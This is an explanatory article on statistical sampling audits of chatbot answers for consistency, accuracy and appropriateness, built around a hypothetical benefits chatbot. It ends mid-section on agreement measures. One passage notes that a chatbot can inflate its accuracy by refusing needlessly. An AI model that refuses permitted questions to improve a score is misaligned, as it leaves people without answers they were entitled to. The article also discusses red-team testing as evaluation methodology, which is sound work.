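# Sampling audits of language model outputs for consistency, factual accuracy and appropriateness

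## What a sampling audit measures

In a sampling audit of a language model, people take a sample of the model's answers, judge each one against written criteria, and use the results to estimate how the model behaves across a much larger body of use. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text in reply to a typed question or instruction, called the prompt. An audit estimates whether a model's answers agree with each other, whether they are true, and whether they suit the person who asked. The method is much older than language models. Factories use it when they test every twentieth item off a production line, and statistical offices use it when they survey some thousands of households to learn about a whole country.

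Auditors sample mainly because checking every answer would take too long. Suppose a state government runs a chatbot that advises residents on benefits and gives 100,000 answers a month. This hypothetical service will be the example throughout. If a caseworker needs five minutes to check one answer against the current rules, checking a month's answers would take more than 8,000 hours, roughly the monthly work of fifty people. Real services are approaching that scale. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the British government's assistant 26,000 questions over two public pilots, on matters from tax to benefits to visas.

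The operator also cannot rely on complaints to reveal errors, because a family that reads a wrong income limit and decides not to apply has no reason to suspect a mistake. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a test set on British public services, is motivated by the same concern that misinformation in this setting can do severe harm that is "likely invisible".

### Why one question has many answers

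A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always yields the same text (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

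Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He traced the cause to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. The order slightly affects rounding, which occasionally changes the model's choice of a token and therefore the text that follows. With rewritten software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds to finish a job that took the standard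 version 26.

Products can also change after they are sampled. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted President Trump on subjects such as the 2020 election. By 1 October it had stopped addressing certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). An audit of the launch-day answers to those questions would have been out of date within about two days.

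An audit therefore samples twice, first from the questions people might ask and then from the answers the system might give to each. If the benefits chatbot gets a question wrong three times in ten, an auditor who asks it once has a 70% chance of missing the problem. Auditors who work from the operator's log get both kinds of sampling at once, because each entry records a question from a real user and the answer that user received. Outside auditors have to enter the questions themselves, so they must decide how many times to repeat each one and over how many days.

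### Populations, frames and units

Sampling audits use terms from survey statistics. The *target population* is everything the audit is meant to describe, here all 100,000 answers the chatbot gave in, say, March. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. The two rarely match. Statistics Canada's *Selection of a sample* gives the standard example of a frame made from telephone numbers, which leaves out every household without a telephone. The chatbot's log might leave out conversations that users deleted, or those that came in through a partner's website. The audit's findings would then apply only to the logged answers, and the auditor should explain to readers how these differ from the target population.

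An outside auditor's sampling frame is usually a list of questions. The result can be treated as a score on those questions or as an estimate for all similar questions people might ask. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance on this distinction in February 2026. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, NIST calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across a broader population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Each needs its own method of computing uncertainty, and NIST notes that evaluators often don't make clear which one they are trying to measure.

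The *unit* is what the auditor counts: a claim, an answer, a conversation or a question. The choice of unit can change the reported error rate even when the evidence is the same. If a chatbot gives 100 answers of five claims each, and ten of those answers contain one false claim each while the rest contain none, then 2% of its claims are false and 10% of its answers contain an error. If the answers came from 50 conversations of two answers each, up to 20% of conversations contained an error. All three figures are correct, and whoever issues a press release will tend to choose the one that suits them.

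A *probability sample* is one in which every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal. An auditor may draw Spanish-language answers at five times the rate of English ones if each Spanish answer then counts a fifth as much in the total. KPU's *Sampling Part 2*, a university textbook chapter, defines a *convenience sample* as one drawn from the part of the population that is close at hand. For the benefits chatbot, that might mean the complaints inbox or twenty questions a manager typed in one afternoon. Such samples can reveal real faults, but their relation to the rest of the answers is unknown, so no calculation can extend the result to those answers.

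Population size usually has little effect on how large a sample an audit needs. Statistics Canada notes that a population of one million and a population of two million need about the same sample for the same precision. If the benefits chatbot's traffic doubled, the number of outputs the auditor had to review would barely change.

The phrase "systematic sampling" has two meanings. In loose use, it means that somebody planned the sample in advance instead of collecting anecdotes. To a statistician, it means taking every k-th unit of an ordered list after a random start, which is more clearly called *interval sampling*. To get 400 answers out of 100,000, the auditor picks a random number from 1 to 250, say 117, and then takes answers 117, 367, 617 and so on. A sampling audit is always systematic in the loose sense, and interval sampling is one of several ways to carry one out. Interval sampling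 can produce a biased sample when the list has a repeating pattern. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* gives the example of a grocery store that lists its staff in sections of ten with the manager first, so that an interval of ten may pick only managers. Chatbot logs also have repeating patterns, and an auditor who pulls one answer every 24 hours sees only what people ask at that hour.

Once the auditor has the answers, someone must give each one a *label*, which is a verdict such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". They choose the label using a *rubric*, a set of written criteria. Rubrics for accuracy and appropriateness differ a good deal in how people write them and how well people apply them, and each kind has its own body of studies.

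### Three properties of an answer

*Consistency* is agreement in substance among answers to the same question across repeats, wordings, users or days. The 80 texts about Feynman differed but agreed in substance, because Queens is in New York City and a reader would learn nothing false from either version. *Factual accuracy* is whether the statements in an answer are true at the time and place that matter to the asker. *Contextual appropriateness* is how well the answer fits the asker's situation, place, language and need, regardless of whether its statements are true.

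One benefits question is enough to show how consistency, factual accuracy and appropriateness differ. Suppose the state pays a heating grant to two-person households with incomes below $2,400 a month, a limit it raised from $2,000 in January. A mother who lives with one child earns $2,100 a month and reads English with difficulty. In March she asks a chatbot whether she can get the grant. She qualifies because her income is below the new limit.

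Suppose the chatbot returns three screens of regulation every time, including the right limit and the legal definition of countable income. The answer is accurate and consistent, but she still doesn't know whether to apply. Public bodies have seen the same problem in their own letters. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation framework for government use of language models in Dutch, includes text simplification as a separate dimension because civil servants tend to write in complex language and municipalities have to reach citizens at every level of literacy.

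Or suppose that the chatbot replies every time, in two plain sentences, that the limit is $2,000 and she earns too much. The answer is consistent and suits her, but it is based on last year's rule. Outdated figures and figures from another state are familiar errors in this field, and *GT-FENG* (2026), a framework for evaluating answers on rule-governed subjects, addresses both. Someone has to check the answer against the current rule, because repeating the question won't reveal such an error.

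Finally, suppose she gets a short, correct yes, but another mother in the same position asks the same question the next day and gets a no. An auditor can find the inconsistency only by comparing the two answers, because consistency is a property of a set of answers. Reading 400 unrelated answers, however carefully, cannot measure it. Answers can also be inconsistent when none of them is false. "You qualify, apply here" and "you may qualify, ask your local office" can both be true, yet they lead one person to apply and another in identical circumstances to contact an office first.

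An audit can also compare a model's answers across users. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits to test whether a model's chance of answering "eligible" changes with the user's apparent identity.

An average accuracy score does not show most of this. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time may always get the same tenth of questions wrong, or it may get every question wrong one time in ten. In the first case, the operator can fix the few topics that fail. In the second, any topic can produce a wrong answer, though a user who asks several times and takes the majority answer will usually be right. Researchers at Princeton made a similar argument to NIST in 2026. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that reliability needs its own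 measures.

Refusals are hard to score in this scheme because a chatbot that declines to answer makes no false statement, so it can raise its accuracy by answering less. The Dutch framework addresses this with a separate dimension, honesty, which covers whether a model's responses indicate when it cannot or should not answer. In an audit of three properties, the rubric must specify in advance how to score refusals. The most natural approach is to count a needless refusal as a failure of appropriateness and report the number of refusals beside the accuracy rate.

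### Sampling error and labelling error

Say the auditor draws 400 of the March answers at random and the checkers label 40 of them inaccurate. The estimate is 10%, or 10,000 inaccurate answers in the month. Another random sample of 400 would have given a slightly different figure, perhaps 9% or 12%. *Sampling error* is the difference between the sample's result and the population's result caused by drawing only some of the units.

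A 95% confidence interval shows how large that difference is likely to be. For 40 out of 400, it runs from about 7% to 13%. ONS, the British statistics office, explains the 95% by imagining 20 random samples, each with its own interval. On average, 19 of the 20 intervals would contain the true value. Strictly, the 95% describes how often the procedure works, and any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. People often take it to mean that there is a 95% chance the true value lies in this particular interval, as ONS itself does on the same page, and for most practical purposes this does little harm.

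*Labelling error* is a wrong verdict on a unit, by a person or a machine, and the interval does not account for it. Suppose the checkers work from an old table of income limits, so they pass one in three wrong answers but never fail a right one. The true error rate is then 15%, which is outside the interval of 7% to 13%. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the same checkers labelled all 100,000 answers, there would be no sampling error, but the result would still be 10%. HSE's *Sampling errors and confidence intervals*, the British workplace-safety regulator's guide to its own survey figures, states that the intervals "reflect sampling variability only" and leave out measurement error and the bias from people who do not respond.

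Two labels can differ without either being a mistake. One rubric may count an outdated limit as wrong while another accepts it because the figure appears in an official document. *GT-FENG* points out that two evaluations of the same answers can report different counts. Both teams may have applied their rubrics correctly, in which case more careful checking would not remove the difference, and the remedy is to publish the rubrics.

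### Audits and adversarial tests

A sampling audit estimates how often something happens when a model is in use. Much of what AI companies publish about the behaviour of their models comes from *adversarial testing*, also called red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Adversarial testing cannot supply that rate, because the testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble.

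Adversarial tests also produce percentages, so they are easily confused with sampling audits. If a team spends a week on trick questions for the benefits chatbot and gets 30 bad answers in 200 attempts, the 15% failure rate describes only those 200 attempts. The month's 100,000 real answers could contain five such failures or five thousand. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the "attack success rate" as an estimate of the chance of success for a particular distribution of attacks, under a particular definition of success, which means little until the researchers have stated both. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the scoring rule, the sampling protocol or the way testers elicit the behaviour will change the rate while the model stays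 the same. An audit's results depend on these choices too, but an audit has the advantage that its sampling protocol ties the rate to a population of answers somebody cares about.

Developers sometimes state that their test results don't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of test conversations built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for "challenging prompts" and "representative prompts", and only results from the representative prompts can help estimate how often users encounter a failure.

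Sampling audits are worse than adversarial tests at finding rare, serious failures. If one answer in 10,000 would lead a family to lose its housing, the benefits chatbot gives about ten such answers a month, and a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none of them. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 harmless answers is 0.77 times as likely if the true harm rate is one in 1,000 as it is if the rate is one in 2,000, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two. A red team that looks for the dangerous answer may find it in an afternoon. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, because the outcome depends heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make. If the team can reproduce a failure, that shows the chatbot is capable of giving that answer, however many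 clean samples came before.

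## Statistical theory and simulations of sample design

A sample design is a rule for choosing which answers to label and a formula, called the *estimator*, for turning the labels into an estimate for the whole population. Statisticians compare designs by their *variance*, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean over all the samples the rule could have produced. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, which is easier to read because it is in percentage points. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. These formulas do not account for labelling error.

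### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample of n answers, every possible set of n answers has the same chance of selection. The estimator is the share of sampled answers that the checkers label inaccurate. If the population holds N answers and the true error rate is p, the variance is very nearly

(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n

The first factor is the *finite-population correction*. For a sample of 400 answers out of 100,000, it equals 0.996, which is too close to 1 to matter. For the same sample from a small service with 1,000 answers a month, it equals 0.6, which lowers the standard error by more than a fifth. Apart from this correction, the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

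Suppose the chatbot's answers fall into three groups. Answers to routine questions about forms and office hours make up 70% of the total, and 5% of them are wrong. Answers about income limits make up 25%, and 15% of them are wrong. The remaining 5% go to households with complicated circumstances, such as shared custody or irregular earnings, and 40% of them are wrong. The true error rate is 9.25%, or 9,250 wrong answers a month. The auditor doesn't know any of these error rates. A simple random sample of 400 answers has a standard error of 1.45 points, so its 95% interval usually extends about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate.

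### Interval sampling and cycles in the log

For an interval sample the estimator is again the plain share of inaccurate answers, but the variance is about

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the labels of two answers in the same interval sample. In a log with no pattern, ρ is close to zero and interval sampling is as precise as simple random sampling. It can be slightly more precise if the error rate drifts over the month, because the sample is spread evenly over the days. The danger lies in the factor n − 1, which is 399 here and turns even a modest positive correlation into a very large variance.

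Rotating requests among servers can produce such a correlation. Suppose the benefits chatbot runs on ten servers in strict rotation, so every tenth log entry comes from the same machine, and one machine still has last year's income limits. That server gets 47.5% of answers wrong and the other nine get 5% wrong, which again makes 9.25% overall. An auditor who takes every 250th entry samples only one server, because 250 is a multiple of ten. The estimate will be near 5% for nine out of ten random starts and near 47.5% for the tenth. For example, a start at entry 117 leads to entries 367, 617 and so on, all ending in 7. If the faulty server handles the entries that end in 7, the auditor will report that nearly half of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

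The estimator is unbiased because its average over all 250 possible starts equals the true value. But a correlation of only 0.19 raises its standard error to about 13 points. An auditor who lands on a healthy server and applies the formula for simple random sampling will report a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The auditor could not detect the error from the sample, since all 400 answers come from one server.

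An interval of 251 would avoid the problem. Because 251 is prime, it shares no factor with ten, so the sample visits each server in turn, and it does not keep landing on the same point in any other cycle shorter than 251 entries. The auditor could also take ten random starts with an interval of 2,500 and use the spread among the ten small samples to get a valid estimate of the standard error. For a log that already exists, though, a computer can draw random entry numbers just as easily. Interval sampling is most useful on a live stream of answers whose final length is not yet known.

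### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the frame into strata and draws a separate random sample from each. This requires knowing every answer's stratum before anyone has labelled it, so auditors use features such as topic, language or length. The estimator multiplies each stratum's observed error rate by the stratum's share of the population and adds up the results. If W is a stratum's share, p its error rate and n its number of labels, the variance is the sum over the strata of

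W² × p(1 − p) / n

with a finite-population correction for each stratum where the sample takes a large part of it.

The auditor then has to divide the 400 labels among the strata. *Proportional allocation* follows the population shares, which gives 280, 100 and 20 labels and a standard error of 1.39 points. This improves on the 1.45 points of a simple random sample because the number of labels in each stratum is fixed, whereas a simple random sample could easily contain anywhere from 11 to 29 answers to the complicated households. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each stratum labels in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), which favours strata that are large or have error rates close to 50%. Here it assigns 229, 134 and 37 labels and has a standard error of 1.33 points, the lowest possible for any division of the 400 labels among these strata.

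Dividing the labels equally, which is many people's first instinct, gives each stratum about 133. The complicated households then make up a third of the sample but only 5% of the population, so the plain average of the labels is 20%, more than double the true rate. Weighting each stratum by its population share removes this bias but leaves a standard error of 1.55 points, slightly worse than with no strata. Equal allocation does measure the hardest stratum much better.

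| Design | Labels per stratum | Inaccurate answers found, on average | Standard error, all answers | Standard error, hardest stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 280, 100, 20 | 37 | 1.45 points | about 11 points |
| Proportional | 280, 100, 20 | 37 | 1.39 points | 11.0 points |
| Neyman | 229, 134, 37 | 46 | 1.33 points | 8.1 points |
| Equal, with weights | 133, 133, 134 | 80 | 1.55 points | 4.2 points |

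The gains in overall precision are modest. A simple random sample would need about 473 labels to be as precise as Neyman allocation with 400, so the best possible design saves 73 labels, or about six hours of a caseworker's time at five minutes per label. Leaving out the weights, by contrast, shifts the estimate by almost 11 points.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report similar results from a simulation using GPT-5.5's real answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test set. Because the correct answers are known, they could hide the labels, audit a small sample and compare the estimate with the true accuracy of 80.54%. They grouped the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence in each and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the root mean squared error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation,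 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation.

Choi and colleagues weighted the strata correctly in all three designs, so equal allocation did poorly because of variance, not bias. GPT-5.5's stated confidence was concentrated in a few bands, and equal allocation put most of the labels in bands with few answers. As a result, 200 equally allocated labels gave about as much precision as 58 proportionally allocated ones. By the ordinary formula, simple random sampling would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying with equal allocation was much less precise than not stratifying.

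The models in these tests were often overconfident, but this does not harm the audit, because the estimator uses confidence only to group answers and calculates each group's error rate from a random sample. A stratifying variable is useful if it separates answers with different error rates, even when its values are inaccurate.

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to find. Choi and colleagues include it as an ideal and describe a two-stage substitute. The auditor labels ten answers from each stratum, uses them to estimate the variability, and then allocates the remaining labels. The estimate adds half a success and half a failure to each stratum so that zero errors in ten does not imply zero variability. Simply pooling the two stages could bias the result, because the first ten labels influence how many more follow. The estimator therefore counts the first-stage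 answers as known and uses only the second stage to estimate the rest of the stratum. For the benefits chatbot, the possible gain over proportional allocation is 0.06 points, which hardly justifies the extra work. Unequal allocation makes more sense when the auditor also has to report on a small group.

### Clustered sampling

In a clustered sample, the auditor draws groups of answers and labels several or all of the answers in each group. Conversations are natural clusters, since a checker often has to read the first four answers to understand the fifth. The estimator is the number of inaccurate answers divided by the number of answers labelled. With m answers in each cluster and a correlation ρ between answers in the same cluster, the variance is that of a simple random sample multiplied by the *design effect*:

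1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 400 labels cover 80 conversations of five answers each, and ρ is 0.3 because a chatbot that gets a household's situation wrong in one answer tends to get it wrong in later ones. The design effect is then 2.2, so the standard error rises from 1.45 to 2.15 percentage points, and the 400 labels carry as much information as 182 independent ones. The variance formula for interval sampling has the same form because an interval sample is a single cluster of 400 answers.

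An auditor can allow for clustering after collecting the answers by using *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced it to language model evaluation, where most test scores still appeared without error bars. The calculation starts from the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of answers in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the overall average. If answers in a cluster tend to be wrong together, these products are positive on balance and the standard error grows.

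Miller found that accounting for clusters of related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. An audit that puts 40 benefits questions to a chatbot in ten languages and treats them as a sample of 400 would likewise understate its standard error.

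Rewordings of one question can be even more alike. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu drew 1,000 samples of 100 problems and measured how much a small open model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the samples contained one variant of each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both designs, but the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74, so going from five variants per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

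Sharing a source doesn't always have such a large effect. Qiu also examined results from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and found a typical correlation within a project of just 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. An auditor who writes ten questions and has a program reword each of them ten ways should expect an effect closer to the mathematics result.

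Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the ten he had drawn, which is another way to allow for clustering, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. He proposes estimating ρ from an earlier audit or a pilot and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated samples, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. But ρ depends on the model as well as the questions, so an estimate from before a major update may no longer apply.

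### Asking the same question more than once

Auditors without access to a log usually draw m questions and ask each one r times. The estimator is the average over all the answers, and its variance has two parts:

between-question variance / m + within-question variance / (m × r)

The *between-question variance* measures how much the chance of a wrong answer differs from question to question. The *within-question variance* measures how much the verdict on one question changes when it is asked again. If they are 0.06 and 0.03, they add up to 0.09, which is p(1 − p) for a chatbot with an error rate p of 10%.

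An auditor who can label 400 answers may ask 400 questions once each, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points, or 100 questions four times each, which gives 2.6 points. Repetition reduces only the error that comes from variation among answers to the same question, so the standard error with 100 questions would not fall below 2.4 points however many times the auditor asked each one.

The best number of times to ask each question depends partly on how long questions take to prepare and answers take to label. A researcher may need an hour to write a benefits question and establish the correct answer, but only a few minutes to check a response. If preparing a question takes eight times as long as labelling an answer, asking each question twice can give the most precise estimate for a given amount of work. The best number is the square root of the product of two ratios, preparation time to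 labelling time and within-question variance to between-question variance. An audit that also measures consistency must repeat its questions whatever these ratios are.

Miller considers a case with more randomness, in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions and the within-question variance is twice the between-question variance. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. However many times each question is repeated, the reduction can't exceed two thirds.

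Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. In another example, the change raises the average score from 67% to 75%. An auditor of the benefits chatbot should in any case use the setting that residents get.

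### Fixed question sets and wider populations

The formula includes a between-question term because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. If a contract requires the chatbot to pass 100 named questions, however, that list is the whole population, and only the within-question term remains. When each of the 100 questions is asked four times, the standard error is then 0.87 points instead of 2.6 for the same labels.

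*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) develops this distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The report, issued in February as NIST guidance AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three tests. The usual method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this method gives valid intervals for the wider population of questions but needlessly wide ones for the fixed list. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a list of questions while the evidence remains too weak to say which is better at such questions in general.

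Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, a type of regression common in other fields. It gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, and uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but it requires extra assumptions about how difficulty is distributed.

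The same regression separates the two kinds of variance. In the BIG-Bench Hard test, a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies both had average scores of about 83%. NIST reports that the models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but that the table questions differed more from one another.

Generalized accuracy also depends on how the questions were chosen. The formula treats them as a random draw from a larger population, which is true of questions sampled from a log. A hundred questions written by a team are a convenience sample, so the interval roughly describes the results to expect if the same team wrote another hundred.

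### Comparing two versions

Auditors often want to know whether an update improved a chatbot. If they sample questions separately for each version, the variance of the difference in average scores is the sum of the two averages' variances. Putting the same questions to both versions subtracts twice the covariance of the averages from that sum. The covariance is positive when the versions tend to fail on the same questions, and Miller expects it to be positive even for unrelated models.

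Suppose the old version of a benefits chatbot gets 40 of 400 questions wrong and the new one gets 28 wrong, an improvement of 3 percentage points. If the auditor used different questions for each version, the standard error of the difference is 1.97 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9, so the update may have had no effect. Now suppose both versions answered the same 400 questions and both got 24 of them wrong. The update then fixed 16 answers and broke four. The paired standard error is 1.11 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2, so the auditor can report an improvement. Pairing takes no extra work, and it gives the developers a useful list of the four answers the update broke.

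### Small samples and zero failures

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and Miller's recommendations both rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation fails for the small, specialised test sets that evaluators increasingly use. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

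The problem is worse for rare errors. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, 13% of random samples of 100 answers will contain no errors. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never fails. With only a few errors, the interval can extend below zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The ordinary method computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is unreliable in a small sample. The Wilson interval contains every true rate under which the observed result would not be surprising, with the standard error computed from that rate. If one of 20 answers to complicated households is wrong, the ordinary interval runs from −5% to 15% and the Wilson interval from 1% to 24%. With 40 errors in 400 answers, the two are almost the same. The Bayesian method starts by treating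 all error rates as equally likely and updates on the labels. The older Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least as often as its confidence level promises, but is usually wider than it needs to be.

Clustering makes small samples even harder to analyze. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the researchers had generated the data from its equations. But when they tested their Bayesian methods under mismatched assumptions, coverage generally fell no lower than that of the ordinary intervals.

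An auditor can calculate a margin of error without assuming that estimates follow a bell curve, but the margin is much wider. Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and any pattern of errors. For 400 proportionally allocated labels, it guarantees with 95% probability that the estimate is off by no more than 6.8 points. The ordinary interval for the same sample of the benefits chatbot is 2.7 points on either side.

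When a sample contains no failures, the auditor can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 400 clean answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 answers a month. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous would take 30,000 clean answers, or 2,500 hours of checking.

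The bound also assumes perfect labels and independent answers. If the checkers miss one failure in three, the bound after 400 answers with no failures found rises to 1.1%. If the 400 answers came from 80 conversations, and the answers within each conversation either all pass or all fail, the auditor has only 80 independent observations and the bound is almost 4%.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

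Developers who commission an audit usually want examples of failures as well as a failure rate. A simple random sample of 400 answers contains only 37 wrong ones on average, so most of the labelling time goes on correct answers. The auditor can find more wrong answers by *oversampling*, or giving answers that look likely to fail a higher chance of selection. To keep the estimated failure rate unbiased, the auditor then weights each sampled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection.

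Suppose the auditor assigns 200 labels to the complicated households and 100 to each of the other two strata. The sample will contain about 100 wrong answers. Each sampled answer represents 25 answers in the population if it concerns a complicated household, 250 if it is an income answer and 700 if it is a routine answer. The weighted estimate is still 9.25% on average, but its standard error rises from 1.45 to 1.78 percentage points. A single extra error or mistaken label among the routine answers moves the estimate by 0.7 points.

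Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*. In operational testing, a software engineering method, testers draw inputs that reflect actual use. The researchers compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative, and used the model's confidence to predict which classifications might be wrong. On a set of 1,821 sentences with a budget of 200 labels, simple random sampling found about 17 failures on average, while a method that gave some sentences a higher chance of selection found about 85.

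That comparison probably makes the second method look better than it is, because the method can draw the same sentence more than once. With 800 labels it found an average of 350 failures, although the classifier's accuracy of 92.25% implies that it misclassified only about 141 of the sentences. A stratified method that never repeats a sentence still found 70 failures with 200 labels, but Asgari and colleagues report that it had the largest estimation errors of the seven methods. Simple random sampling was among the most accurate for estimating the rate. The study tested one small classifier and repeated each experiment 30 times, so the exact ranking may not hold for a chatbot that writes full answers.

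The same conflict arises among the possible answers to a single question. *Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024) looks for dangerous answers to questions such as whether one can ignore a court summons. The method varies the temperature between queries so that the answers cover a chosen range of probabilities, including unlikely ones. It also records how probable each answer's words would have been at the model's normal setting. In 1,000 answers to the summons question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ordinary sampling found six dangerous ones. Output scouting found 19 when set to target an even spread of probabilities and 28 when set to favour unlikely answers.

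Only the six dangerous answers sampled at the normal temperature can be used to estimate a rate. They suggest that the model gives a dangerous answer 0.6% of the time, with a Wilson interval of about 0.3% to 1.3%. The 28 came from altered temperatures, so 2.8% is not the rate a user would see at the normal setting. To correct for this, an auditor could in principle weight each answer by its probability at the normal setting divided by its probability at the altered one. But both are products of up to 30 token probabilities, so the weights would vary enormously and a handful of answers would dominate the estimate.

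Ordinary sampling of the same model found no dangerous answers among 1,000 responses to the question "Can I fire an employee for being pregnant?", which puts the upper bound on their rate at 0.3%. Output scouting found 43 dangerous answers to the same question. An operator who saw only the ordinary sample might have concluded that the model was safe on this subject.

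## Repeated-query experiments on consistency

To measure consistency, an auditor asks a model the same question several times and compares the answers. The simplest test repeats the prompt exactly. Other tests change the wording, the apparent user or the date.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Wording, user details, settings, day | Randomness in the model or its servers |
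| Rewording | The phrasing | Meaning, user details, settings, day | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Users | Details about the asker | Question, settings, day | Different treatment of different people |
| Days | The date | Wording, user details, settings | A change in the product or its sources |

When an auditor compares answers across wordings, users or days, some of the differences are random. If the benefits chatbot gives different answers to two mothers in the same position, it may be responding to how one of them described herself, or it may give a wrong answer one time in five no matter who asks. The auditor can only find out by repeating each mother's query several times, so exact repeats are the baseline for every other test.

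The change must also not alter the correct answer. "Can I get the grant?" and "Am I eligible for the grant?" should get the same verdict, but "Will I get the grant?" may not, because an eligible household can still miss out if the money runs out. Similarly, a test can change the asker's name but not the size of her household, which affects her eligibility.

### Measures of agreement

Consistency is agreement in substance, so checkers first group the answers to each question by meaning. Suppose the benefits chatbot answers one question ten times, and seven answers mean "eligible", two mean "not eligible" and one means "ask your local office".

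*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs of answers that fall in the same group. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 21 match on "eligible" and one on "not eligible", so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or 49%. This is well below the 70% share of the most common answer because every minority answer differs from all seven majority answers.

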